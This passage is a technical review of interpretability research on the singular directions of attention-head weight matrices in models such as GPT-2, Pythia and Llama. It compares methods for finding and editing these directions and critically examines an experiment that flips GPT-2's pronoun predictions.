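So they tested greater unevenness in the toy model. They froze the features, stretched them along one random direction until the unevenness reached 50, and trained only the head. The average cosine between each feature of interest and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75 (an angle of at most 41 degrees), even when the unevenness was near the maximum seen in GPT-2. This result is weaker than it looks because the head had ten singular vectors in a ten-dimensional space, and a random direction would have an average best match of about 0.61 with any such set. The features of interest also started out perpendicular to one another, and the stretch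 affected only one direction at a time. Undoing the whitening improved the match considerably, but doing this in a real model requires knowing how the features are distributed.

A head can also have more features to match than it has dimensions. In one set of runs, a head with five dimensions had to learn between five and ten pairs of query and key features. It kept separate directions for the pairs with the highest target scores and put all the weakest pairs on the direction with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish those weakest pairs, so it could match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. If language models do the same, editing one of such a head's strongest directions would mostly affect one pair, while editing its weakest direction would affect several.

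### Sparse attention decomposition

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with its singular vectors, so the test has to be indirect. Franco and Crovella (2024) had already suggested one in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. Each singular direction contributes one term to an attention score. If the directions match features, and a pair of tokens contains only a few features that the head uses, then a few terms should account for the score, a property called sparse attention decomposition.

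They ran GPT-2 Small on 256 prompts from the indirect object identification (IOI) task and separated signal from noise. The noise is the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and the signal is the large positive terms left over. Suppose the terms are 5, 3, 1, −0.5, −1 and −2. The negative terms and the 1 add up to −2.5, and including the 3 would push the total above zero, so the signal is the 5 and the 3. In GPT-2 the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer out of 64, and often two or three. The directions in the signal varied with the input.

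In later work, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella decompose relative attention, the score of one token minus the average score of the other tokens. This is a better quantity to use because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

They applied this to Pythia-160M, a small open model with checkpoints saved throughout training, using one IOI prompt and 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the task. By the end of training, one to four directions were typically enough to rebuild a head's relative attention, fewer than at the start, though some heads stayed less sparse than others. In GPT-2, they averaged over 128 prompts and again found that most heads needed only a few directions, though the number varied with the head's role.

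Other directions can be active even when the count is low. Suppose a head has one term of 5, 31 terms of 1 and 32 terms of −1. The total is 4, so a single direction is enough to rebuild it, but the other 63 terms mostly cancel one another. An edit that disturbed this balance could change attention a lot. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore also use a sparsity measure that includes the cancelling terms. It divides the square of the terms' average size by the average of their squares. It is 1 if all 64 terms are equally large and 1/64 if only one is non-zero. In this example it would be 0.82, which is hardly sparse. In Pythia this measure fell during training too.

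The directions that contributed most were often among those with the smallest singular values. This fits the truncation results for RoBERTa, where singular values alone were a poor guide to which QK directions a head needed. A likely explanation is that earlier layers write some features so strongly into the residual stream that a head can respond to them through a direction with a small singular value.

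But this finding also doesn't fit well with the toy model, where larger singular values went with higher target scores and the direction with the smallest singular value was a mix of the remaining features. If crowded heads in Pythia worked like the toy model, some of the directions they use most would also be the most mixed. The toy model may not reproduce this pattern because its features all had similar strengths.

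As a control, they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values. The sparsity disappeared, so a few large singular values can't have caused it. But the rotated matrix computes different scores from the original, so the control compares a trained head with a scrambled one. It doesn't show that the singular directions describe the head better than another way of splitting the same matrix would.

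Sparsity is expected if singular vectors align with features, but it could also arise without alignment. Some singular vectors may point in directions that many features share, because the features of real models crowd together. Such a direction could contribute strongly to a score without representing anything in particular. Relative attention removes what all the keys share, but not what the queries share. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella accept that some singular vectors may be like this, but argue that many others are unaffected, because several studies, including earlier work by two of them, have found interpretable directions.

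### Reading directions in words

In an early attempt to interpret singular vectors, Beren Millidge and Sid Black (2022) multiplied those of GPT-2's OV and MLP matrices by the matrix that turns residual vectors into logits, then listed the tokens with the highest scores. Many of the lists had a recognisable theme. Removing a direction affected tokens with related meanings, but Millidge and Black found it surprisingly hard to change the network's final output, apparently because many layers do similar processing.

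A readable list is only modest evidence about what a head does. The SVD of a table of word counts also produces themed lists of words, even though such a table computes nothing. The method also assumes that the direction affects the output directly, which is more plausible in late layers than in early ones. It suits OV directions much better than QK directions, because QK directions affect where a head attends and don't write to the residual stream.

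CLIP makes this kind of translation easier because it places images and text in the same space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) took the OV matrices from the last four layers of a CLIP image model and described each singular vector as a weighted sum of up to five text phrases. A sum can express combinations that the single nearest phrase would miss, such as a direction that stands for a red apple when the list of phrases contains only "red" and "apple".

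For the top direction of head 8 in layer 23, the phrases included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For the top direction of head 7 in layer 22, they included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". These sets are strikingly consistent, but the algorithm encourages consistency by scoring a phrase higher if it resembles those already picked. A coherent description is therefore weak evidence that the direction is coherent, unless the phrases also reconstruct it well. Gentile and colleagues measure both the coherence of the phrases and how well they reconstruct the direction.

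In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe the kind of text that activates individual QK and OV directions in Llama 3.2-1B. They covered the three strongest directions of each matrix in every head. They scored each description by how well it predicted which other passages would activate the direction, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.143 is random guessing.

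Head 25 of layer 11 gives the clearest example. The query side of its second QK direction responded to words about festivals (score 0.96), and the key side responded to months, holidays and seasonal events (score 1.00). One of its OV directions carried references to pumpkin spice and Halloween. In a sample text, the word "pumpkin" attended to the earlier "Halloween", which would let the head add the holiday sense to "pumpkin". Zeroing the singular value of the second QK direction weakened this attention. The head also has directions that respond to places, so a single label such as "the Halloween head" would be misleading.

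Cho and colleagues warn that the high scores do not prove the directions are meaningful, because other researchers have used the same technique to get plausible descriptions of random directions. Many directions scored zero. The intervention is stronger evidence that the direction matters for that piece of attention, but it does not rule out other effects. Cho and colleagues read only the three strongest directions, which leaves out the weak ones that contributed most in several Pythia heads.

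Their examples raise another problem for editing. The positive and negative ends of a direction are described separately, since the texts that activate them strongly may be unrelated. In a QK matrix, a negative activation on the query side multiplied by a negative one on the key side still raises the score. A single QK direction can therefore match two unrelated pairs of features, one at each end, and changing σ changes how the head responds to both.

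### What the SVD imposes

The SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the features are perpendicular. Suppose a QK matrix is the sum of two equally strong terms, one for each of two feature pairs. The key features are perpendicular, but the query features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The stronger singular direction has a u halfway between the two query features, and the weaker one's u points along their difference, so neither matches a feature. If we remove the stronger direction, hoping to switch off one pair, both pairs' scores fall from 1 to 0.2.

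In the toy model, training pushes the relevant features apart until they are perpendicular. That seems reasonable for one head that uses a few features. But GPT-2 Small has 144 heads reading from the same 768 dimensions, and the features each head uses would have to be perpendicular to one another. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella studied only one head at a time and left open how multiple heads share the space.

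A separate problem is that near-equal singular values leave the individual vectors poorly determined, and the QK spectra of language models are fairly flat. The toy experiments provide little evidence on this because, whenever there were several pairs, each had a different target score, which kept the singular values apart. If two features mattered equally, the SVD would not necessarily separate them. The subspace spanned by the neighbouring directions can still be reliable then, and editing them as a group would make more sense than choosing one.

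The SVD also can't return more directions than the head has dimensions, so if a head uses more features than that, some features have to share directions.

### Starting from the feature instead

One way around these problems is to choose a feature and then look for the directions that carry it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a query q and two keys. One key matches the query on the chosen feature, the other doesn't, and as far as possible nothing else differs. They average the product qkᵀ over many examples for the matching keys and again for the non-matching ones. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves the part of the interaction that comes from the feature:

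ΔC = average of qkᵀ (match) − average of qkᵀ (no match)

They then take the SVD of this difference. The feature's rank is the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of the difference's squared entries, and the singular vectors show where the feature lies in the query and key spaces. This SVD describes how the model responds to data, so it can find a multi-dimensional feature that no singular vector of the weights matches.

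They tested the method on small heads trained to retrieve items by two hidden variables. The method recovered the correct rank of both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the head compressed the variables into a shared space and the method gave the wrong ranks.

One study examined heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, had rank one. The researchers swapped the category part of two keys, so that an animal's key carried the signal for a fruit and vice versa. Much of the attention moved to the new token, far more than when they swapped a random subspace of the same size. Some attention stayed on the original token, so the heads must also have been using something else.

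Other features needed more dimensions. In a second task, the prompt puts nine objects in labelled boxes and asks which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the box from the object's position in the list or its identity. Position usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

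Identity in these heads is therefore a bad target for editing a single direction. Even if one singular vector of the QK matrix lay entirely inside the identity subspace, it would cover only one of about ten dimensions. Category is a more promising target, since it needs only one dimension per category. Lee and colleagues don't establish whether the weights' singular vectors align with these subspaces, so their results neither confirm nor refute alignment in general.

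The drawback is that the researcher has to know what to look for and build matched examples. The chosen feature may also not be the unit the head uses. In the small trained heads, a variable the researchers had defined as one feature turned out to be split into independent components.

### Learning the parts from the whole model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, drop both the list of features and the requirement that directions be perpendicular. Like the SVD, their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, but training determines the parts, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. For each token, a second network estimates which parts the model needs. Training favours using few parts and penalises any change in the model's output when the unneeded ones are weakened or removed in any combination. Some combinations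 are random, and an optimiser searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

This method finds the pieces of the weights that affect the output, so it takes the later layers into account. The SVD is computed from one matrix alone and finds the directions that pass signals through it most strongly.

Researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and an average of 205 of those were active at each token. When the researchers repeated the training with between half and four times as many parts available, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that the method wasn't just dividing the model more finely because more parts were available.

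In one attention layer with six heads and a head dimension of 128, the query weights had 15 parts in use and the key weights had 48. Ignoring a small remainder that the parts don't cover, the QK matrix of any head in this layer therefore has a rank of at most 15, far lower than the spectra of typical QK matrices would suggest. Some of the parts are easy to describe. For example, one query part is active on forms of "to be" and interacts with a key part that is active on "it".

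The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, and all the parts together gave 2.72. Keeping only the parts that the second network marked as necessary raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original had reached after a tenth of its training. A search for damaging combinations of parts had changed the output moderately after 20 steps of optimisation, and after 160 the output bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but such a large change leaves some doubt about whether every "unneeded" part is unused.

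They also found the two-ended problem here. Some parts contributed to two unrelated computations, one when the activation was positive and the other when it was negative. They added a training penalty to encourage such parts to separate.

| | SVD of a head's weights | Contrastive covariances | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The weights | A chosen feature and matched examples | Training on a large body of text |
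| Number of directions | At most the head dimension | As many as the feature takes up | Can exceed the rank |
| Perpendicular directions | Always | Within one feature | Not required |
| Parts that span several heads | No | No | Yes |

The last row could matter most for editing. Nearly all the query and key parts in that attention layer had some weight in every head. The pair with the largest weights helps the model attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. It was strongest in the head that researchers would ordinarily call the previous-token head, but it favoured nearby tokens in other heads too. Deleting the matching singular direction from that one head would leave the mechanism in place in the others.

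## Choosing which directions to edit

GPT-2 Small has more than 18,000 query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) directions that a small edit could target to change its answers. The quickest way to choose is to take those with the largest singular values, which requires only the weights. The other methods require prompts, and some also require training.

### The case for the largest singular values

In *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) argue for choosing the top singular directions. They edit vision-language models, which sometimes describe objects that aren't in the image, by removing the top one to three QK directions from every head in the middle third of the layers. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this takes away more of the QK matrix's strength than removing the same number of other directions would.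 They suspect that the top directions carry general habits, such as expecting objects that usually appear together, which can outweigh the evidence in the image. Removing these directions slightly reduced the number of invented objects, while removing random ones hardly changed it.

The theorem doesn't account for the vectors the matrix acts on, though. Removing a QK direction changes the score of a token pair by σ(x_query·u)(x_key·v). The size of this change is at most σ times the product of the two residual vectors' lengths, and it reaches that limit only if x_query is parallel to u and x_key is parallel to v. A singular value therefore limits the effect of an edit, but the actual effect may be far smaller. Tiwari and colleagues derive a similar limit and use it to argue that their edit has few side effects. But the limit is higher for the directions they remove than for any other set of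 the same number of directions.

Their choice of layers also fits poorly with the argument from size, because they pick the largest directions within a head but do so in the layers where those directions dominate least. They measured how much of each QK matrix's squared strength the top three directions hold. In early layers the share reached 36% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 71% in Pixtral-12B, and it was lowest in the middle third. They chose the middle layers because removing three directions there leaves most of the matrix intact.

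### What an OV direction contributes to an answer

Suppose an edit changes the activation of an OV direction from a to a′. The head's output then changes by σ(a′ − a)v, and the logit difference between "he" and "she" changes by roughly

σ · (a′ − a) · v·(w_he − w_she) / s

where w_he and w_she are the vectors that the unembedding matrix uses to score the two words, and s is the scale factor from the last layer normalisation. (This covers only the direct route to the output, because later layers can also respond to v.) The singular value is only one of three factors here.

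Ahmad and colleagues give the first two factors for several directions that GPT-2 Small could use in the gender pronoun task. The table shows six, with σ multiplied by the difference in mean activation between the two kinds of prompt. L11.H7.SV0 is the direction with the largest singular value in layer 11, head 7, with all indices counted from zero. The last column comes from a training procedure described below.

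| Direction | σ | Activation, "he" prompts | Activation, "she" prompts | σ × difference | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11.H7.SV0 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.42 | 0.00001 |
| L10.H9.SV0 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| L10.H9.SV1 | 7.87 | −0.241 | 0.512 | 5.9 | 0.82 |
| L9.H7.SV1 | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| L9.H7.SV0 | 9.23 | −0.334 | −0.174 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| L6.H3.SV30 | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

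L11.H7.SV0 has by far the largest singular value in the table, and the words it promotes most are "herself", "Her" and "her", but its activation is almost the same whether the prompt is about David or Mary. Giving it the activation from the other kind of prompt would therefore move the output by only 0.42 along v. The same swap in L10.H9.SV0, which has less than half the singular value, would move it by 8.5, or 20 times as far.

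The best direction also depends on the kind of edit. Multiplying σ by c changes the output by (c − 1)σa, which depends on the activation itself, not on how it differs between prompts. Doubling σ for L11.H7.SV0 would add about 17 along v on every prompt. Doubling it for L10.H9.SV0 would add −2.5 on "he" prompts and 6.0 on "she" prompts. If v in L11.H7.SV0 favours "she" over "he", as its word list suggests, doubling σ would push all the answers towards "she". Ahmad and colleagues don't report this edit, so its effect is unknown. Still, a direction that can't distinguish two kinds of prompt can be an effective way to bias the model. To reverse both answers by rescaling one direction, we would need one whose activation changes sign between the two kinds of prompt, such as L10.H9.SV0.

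### Learning a mask

Instead of ranking directions by a formula, Ahmad and colleagues let training choose them. They keep GPT-2's weights fixed and give every singular direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1. They do this for the MLP matrices as well as for QK and OV. Training works as follows:

1. They run a prompt and a corrupted version of it, with a small change that alters the right answer.
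2. For OV and MLP directions, the mask m mixes the two activations, so that a direction contributes σ(m·a + (1 − m)·a_corrupt)v. At m = 1 it works normally. At m = 0 it carries only what it would carry for the corrupted prompt.
3. For QK directions, the mask just multiplies σ, so m = 0 deletes the direction. Ahmad and colleagues avoid mixing here because combining two sets of scores in one softmax could give misleading attention.
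4. They compare the masked model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, using the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.
5. They add a penalty on the sum of the masks and adjust the masks by gradient descent to lower the total:

loss = KL(original ‖ masked) + λ · Σ m

A mask stays high only if lowering it would change the model's predictions enough to outweigh the reduction in the penalty. Ahmad and colleagues then count every direction with a mask above 0.01 as kept.

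This explains why L11.H7.SV0 ended up with a mask near zero. If the corrupted prompt is about someone of the other gender, closing the mask replaces an activation of about 0.755 with one of about 0.774, and the model's predictions hardly change. But that only shows the direction doesn't distinguish the two prompts. Masking it this way doesn't test the effect of deleting it, which would remove its whole contribution of about 17.

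Ahmad and colleagues conclude that high masks go to directions with both a large singular value and activations that separate the two kinds of prompt. One of their examples, L6.H3.SV30, doesn't fit. This direction promotes forms of "they" and has a mask of 1.00, but its singular value is small, and the product of its singular value and activation separation is even smaller than that of L11.H7.SV0. The mask may be high because the loss compares all next-token probabilities, so a direction that affects "they" can matter even if it doesn't help the model choose between "he" and "she". A direction in layer 6 can also affect the answer through later layers, and the product doesn't include that effect.

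The masks were tested on the indirect object (IOI), pronoun and Greater-Than tasks. A Greater-Than prompt reads "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", and any two-digit number above 14 completes it correctly. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked model has the same top prediction as the original model.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
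|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

A KL divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model gives the original's predictions about 19% less probability, on a geometric average. The pronoun results are good, and the IOI results are reasonable given how much the mask removes. On Greater-Than, an exact match of 0.33 means that about two in three predictions changed, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of pruning as minimal. Many completions are correct in this task, so a changed prediction isn't necessarily wrong, but without an accuracy figure we can't tell how well the masked model still performs it.

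Small percentages can also hide large numbers. GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 non-zero singular directions across its attention and MLP matrices, so the masks kept roughly 3,200 for IOI and 1,200 for pronouns. That is a big reduction, but nowhere near a handful. (Ahmad and colleagues also give a sparsity of 98.66% for IOI, which counts the hundreds of directions per head that are zero by construction.)

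They report that the learned masks gave a substantially lower KL divergence than keeping the largest singular values or a random selection. This is the most direct comparison of the rules, but their tables don't include the figures. The truncation experiments on RoBERTa are better evidence against choosing by size alone, because a ranking that included activations clearly beat a ranking by σ.

A low mask can also mean that another direction has the same function. In head 9.1, which GPT-2 uses for the Greater-Than task, the 26th QK direction gave its highest score to the last two digits of the first year in 91% of prompts, yet its mask was close to zero. The 32nd did so in only 73% and had a mask of 1.00. The penalty favours dropping duplicates, so which one training keeps may be partly arbitrary. Editing the kept direction could then fail because the dropped one is still active in the unmasked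 model.

### Head 9.6 and the first token

Ahmad and colleagues looked closely at head 9.6, one of the name movers in the IOI task. Three of its QK directions stood out, here counted from one:

- The first direction gives the first token of the prompt a far higher activation than any later token. Its mask was 0.53.
- The seventh direction separates names from actions. It adds 3.5 to the attention score of names on average and subtracts 4.4 from words like "went" and "gave". Its mask was 0.64.
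- The 28th direction responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. Its mask was 0.97.

A QK mask multiplies the singular value directly, so training roughly halved the head's strongest direction and left the 28th almost unchanged. Three directions are too few to establish a general relation between the size of a direction's singular value and its usefulness, but selecting only the top few would have missed the one most important for this task.

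The measurements fit the labels only loosely. The word "and" scored between 2.9 and 3.9 along the 28th direction, higher than the second mention of "Kevin", so the direction doesn't respond only to names. Ahmad and colleagues found that the 20th direction in head 10.0 favoured the correct one of two names in 54% to 59% of prompts. The low end of that range is barely above the 50% expected by chance. They say the range closely matches the model's success rate on the task, but they report 79% accuracy for the full model.

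Ahmad and colleagues found that, as in head 9.6, the top QK direction marks the first token in heads 9.9 and 10.0, the other two name movers, and in heads 5.5 and 9.1, which matter for Greater-Than. In heads like these, editing the QK direction with the largest singular value changes how much attention goes to the start of the text, whatever the text is about.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. In many models, the spare attention goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Weakening the singular direction that produces this sink could shift attention onto other tokens and make the head copy them when it shouldn't.

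Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that attention sinks in Llama 2 depend on the weakest singular directions of the unembedding matrix. He took the matrix's SVD and sorted its directions into 20 bands from strongest to weakest. The weakest band, which holds 5% of the directions, has little direct effect on which word comes next. But when Cancedda filtered the output of an early MLP in the 13-billion-parameter model, predictions stayed poor until he let that band through. This MLP writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely in the weakest band, and later heads use it as their sink.

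Two further tests support this explanation. Cancedda first swapped the filtered components between texts, position by position. This left the first token's vector intact, because that token is the same in every text, and the weakest band no longer had a special effect. When he filtered only the first token, the special effect returned. When he kept that band but removed another quarter of the directions after layer 12, the prediction loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Filters that disrupted the sink often made the model repeat itself, which fits the idea that heads copy too much when there is no sink for spare attention.

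Attention sinks therefore depend on the strongest direction of several QK matrices in GPT-2 and on the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix in Llama 2. These findings are compatible, because a sink should attract attention strongly and affect the next word as little as possible. They come from different models, so nobody has shown that a single direction plays both roles. But Cancedda's tests show that a direction can be weak in one matrix and still essential to the rest of the model.

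### Tracing directions from a single prompt

A learned mask selects one set of directions for a whole task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead presents ACC++, a method for finding the directions that made a head attend to a particular token in a particular prompt. ACC++ needs one run of the model, with no training and no corrupted prompts.

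ACC++ starts with a head and a pair of tokens, such as the final "to" attending to "Mary". It takes what the embedding and each earlier head and MLP wrote to the residual stream at "to" and measures how much lies along each singular direction u of the head's QK matrix. Each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction is a candidate signal, which gives about 7,500 candidates for a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Each candidate contributes to the score of every visible token, and these contributions sum to the head's exact scores.

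ACC++ then ranks the candidates with integrated gradients, a method that raises all the scores gradually from zero to their real values and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight along the way. If C_ij is what candidate i adds to the score of token j, and p_j(t) is the attention on token j when the scores are at a fraction t of their full size, the effect on attention to token s is

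IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) · (C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)) dt

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to token s with what it adds to the other tokens on average. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and one candidate adds 3 to both scores while another adds 1 to the first token's score and subtracts 1 from the second's. The first candidate gets zero, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the softmax. The second gets 0.38, which is the whole increase in attention to the first token, from 50% to 88%. The singular value affects the ranking only through C_ij, so a weak direction can rank first if an earlier component writes strongly along it.

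Finally, ACC++ removes candidates from the top of the ranking until the attention weight falls below a threshold, usually between 1.5 and 2.5 times what the token would get if attention were even. The removed candidates are the signals. ACC++ repeats this for the key side using the v's, then traces the earlier heads that produced the signals. It ranks the candidates only once, before removing any, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. It also can't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

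In models with rotary position embedding (RoPE), Franco and colleagues move the rotation into the token vectors so that they don't need a separate QK matrix for every distance. They replace the query token's vector x with x W_Q R W_Q⁺, where R is the rotation for the query's position and W_Q⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_Q, which satisfies W_Q⁺W_Q = I. Multiplying the new vector by W_Q gives x W_Q R, the rotated query that the model uses. They treat keys the same way. Each head then needs only one SVD, that of W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the scores remain exact at every distance.

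This solves the problem for analysis but not for editing, because the model rotates the query after multiplying by W_Q. Rescaling a singular direction of the folded matrix therefore generally doesn't correspond to any fixed change in the stored weights. Franco and colleagues also fold bias terms into the token vectors, whereas Ahmad and colleagues fold them into the matrix before taking the SVD. The two groups can get different singular directions for the same head, so a direction's number in one paper doesn't identify it in the other.

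Most of the signals ACC++ found used a single singular direction. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, a typical trace had 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. In Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from about 7,100 to 215. Removing or strengthening the signals changed IOI performance much more than doing the same to random signals, even though the residual vectors barely changed. So the directions ACC++ finds seem to affect the answer as well as the attention.

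Franco and colleagues tested whether the signals were interpretable by having a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. They then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is lenient, since a description only has to do reliably better than chance, and typical accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively. Gemma-2 2B, the largest model, scored lowest on both measures. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to choose directions by reading their descriptions, though three models aren't enough to establish a trend.

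The traces also show that the right choice can depend on the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, they fell into two clear groups by name order. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 used this to find it. When the correct name came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure, and the combined signals entering its query pointed in a direction partly opposite to that in the first group. Pythia-160M was more sensitive to the wording of the template than to name order. An edit chosen from one kind of prompt could therefore leave the answers to another kind unchanged, even for the same task and head.

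## Flipping an answer by editing output-value directions

Ahmad and colleagues' pronoun experiment is the clearest published case of flipping an answer with singular directions. They edited a few output-value (OV) directions so that GPT-2 Small preferred "she" after "So David is a really great friend, isn't" and "he" after similar sentences about women. How often this worked depended on how much they amplified the edit and which pronoun the model originally preferred.

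### Fixed output directions

Multiplying the output vector v of an OV direction by the unembedding matrix W_U gives a list of scores, vW_U, one for each token in the vocabulary. The list depends only on the weights, and the prompt scales it by σ(x·u). Ahmad and colleagues call these lists "logit receptors".

For L10.H9.SV0, the tokens with the highest scores include "her", "she" and "herself". For L9.H7.SV1, they include "his", "he" and "himself". The feminine direction, L10.H9.SV0, also matters when the answer is "he" because its activation changes sign, so it promotes feminine words on "she" prompts and suppresses them on "he" prompts.

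The SVD gives any OV matrix fixed output directions, even one filled with random numbers. The empirical finding is that some of these directions favour a recognisable group of words, and that the activations follow the meaning of the prompt. *HeadEdit* (2026) describes an editing method that also combines a fixed vocabulary pattern with a coefficient that varies with the prompt, but its directions come from a subspace linked to a behaviour, not from an OV matrix.

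### Swapping the activations

Ahmad and colleagues ran "he" prompts and "she" prompts separately and recorded the average activation of each direction in each group. Then, for each prompt, they compared a direction's actual activation a with the average a′ from the opposite group, and computed

edit = c · Σ σ(a′ − a)v

where the sum runs over the chosen directions and c is a scale factor. They added this vector to the residual stream at the final position, after the last layer. The final layer normalisation and the unembedding then produced the new logits.

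At c = 1, the edit replaces each direction's contribution with its average contribution on prompts of the other kind. For example, on a typical "he" prompt, it changes the output of L10.H9.SV0 along v from −2.5 to 6.0, the usual value for a "she" prompt.

When c is above 1, the edit overshoots a′. The direction behaves as if its activation were a + c(a′ − a), which in this example is 1.6 at c = 2, 4.4 at c = 5 and 18.2 at c = 20, or 28 times the average activation on "she" prompts. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as amplifying the singular value, but they amplify only the difference between the two activations, which isn't equivalent to multiplying σ by c in the weights.

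The edit also requires knowing the right answer in advance, because the prompt's label determines which average to use as the target. A permanent weight edit couldn't depend on that label. The paper doesn't report testing whether multiplying the singular values by −1 would work instead, but it might, since the activations of the likely candidates have opposite signs in the two groups. For L10.H9.SV0, this would change −0.273 to 0.273 on "he" prompts and 0.652 to −0.652 on "she" prompts, so it would push "she" prompts further than a swap does and "he" prompts less far.

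### Which directions they swapped

The paper doesn't give a full list of the swapped directions or count them. It describes them as the gender-sensitive directions with high learned masks, and four of the directions in its table of examples fit this description:

| Direction | Favours | σ | Activation, "he" prompts | Activation, "she" prompts | σ × difference (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9.H7.SV1 | "he", "his" | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 |
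| L11.H8.SV6 | "he", "his" | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 3.6 |
| L10.H9.SV0 | "she", "her" | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 |
| L10.H9.SV1 | "she", "her" | 7.87 | −0.241 | 0.512 | 5.9 |

The number is probably four, out of more than 9,000 OV directions in the model. But the table lists only a selection of examples, so there could be others.

### How many answers flipped

Ahmad and colleagues tested the edit on 150 "he" prompts and 156 "she" prompts. The flip rate is the share of the model's original "he" predictions that became "she", or the reverse. A negative logit difference means the model gives the wrong pronoun a higher logit than the correct one.

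| Scale | "He" flipped to "she" | Logit difference, "he" prompts | "She" flipped to "he" | Logit difference, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | +2.53 | – | +2.84 |
| 1 | 83.5% | −1.10 | 4.7% | +1.01 |
| 2 | 100% | −3.82 | 67.0% | −1.73 |
| 5 | 100% | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 |
| 10 | 100% | −23.96 | 100% | −22.37 |
| 15 | 100% | −34.16 | 100% | −32.72 |
| 20 | 100% | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 |

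In the main text, they write that these interventions flip pronoun predictions with "perfect accuracy". The edit flipped every prediction in both the "he" and "she" groups only when it was scaled up at least fivefold. Without amplification, it flipped most "he" predictions but almost none of the "she" predictions.

The flip rates also count only the prompts where the model originally predicted the correct pronoun. The paper doesn't give these totals, but its percentages are possible only if there were 79 correct "he" predictions and 106 correct "she" predictions. On the other 121 prompts, about 40% of the test set, the model predicted the wrong pronoun or some other word. The unamplified edit flipped 71 of the 185 correct predictions, or 38%.

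A negative logit difference doesn't guarantee a flip, because a third word can score higher than both pronouns. At twofold scale, the average difference on "she" prompts was −1.73 with a standard deviation of 0.61, so "he" must have outscored "she" on nearly all of them. Yet only 67% of the "she" predictions became "he". In the remaining cases, another word, perhaps "it", most likely scored highest.

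On some "she" prompts, the unedited model had wrongly predicted "he". The edit was supposed to push these prompts further towards "he", but from fivefold scale upwards it changed a third of the predictions to "she" (about two prompts out of six, judging from the percentages). The edit pulls each activation towards the "he" average and then past it, so if an activation was already beyond that average, the edit would push it back towards "she". The activation spreads that Ahmad and colleagues report, around 0.03, look too small for this. But the edited logit differences vary far more between prompts than those spreads would allow, so some activations may lie further from the average than the reported figures suggest.

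### Why "she" was harder to flip

The logit differences suggest an explanation other than GPT-2 representing "she" more robustly than "he". Swapping the two averages should push both groups by about the same amount, in opposite directions. Instead, the unamplified edit lowered the logit difference by 3.63 on "he" prompts and by only 1.83 on "she" prompts. Going from scale 1 to scale 2 lowered it by 2.7 in both groups, as expected.

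Compared with this steady 2.7, the first step was about 0.9 too large on "he" prompts and about 0.9 too small on "she" prompts, so both errors are towards "she". The same 0.9 appears when only some of the directions are swapped. Something therefore seems to have shifted every edited run towards "she", regardless of the directions edited or the size of the edit. A small mismatch in how the original and edited logits were calculated, such as a missing bias term, could cause this. An edited run at scale 0 would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't include one.

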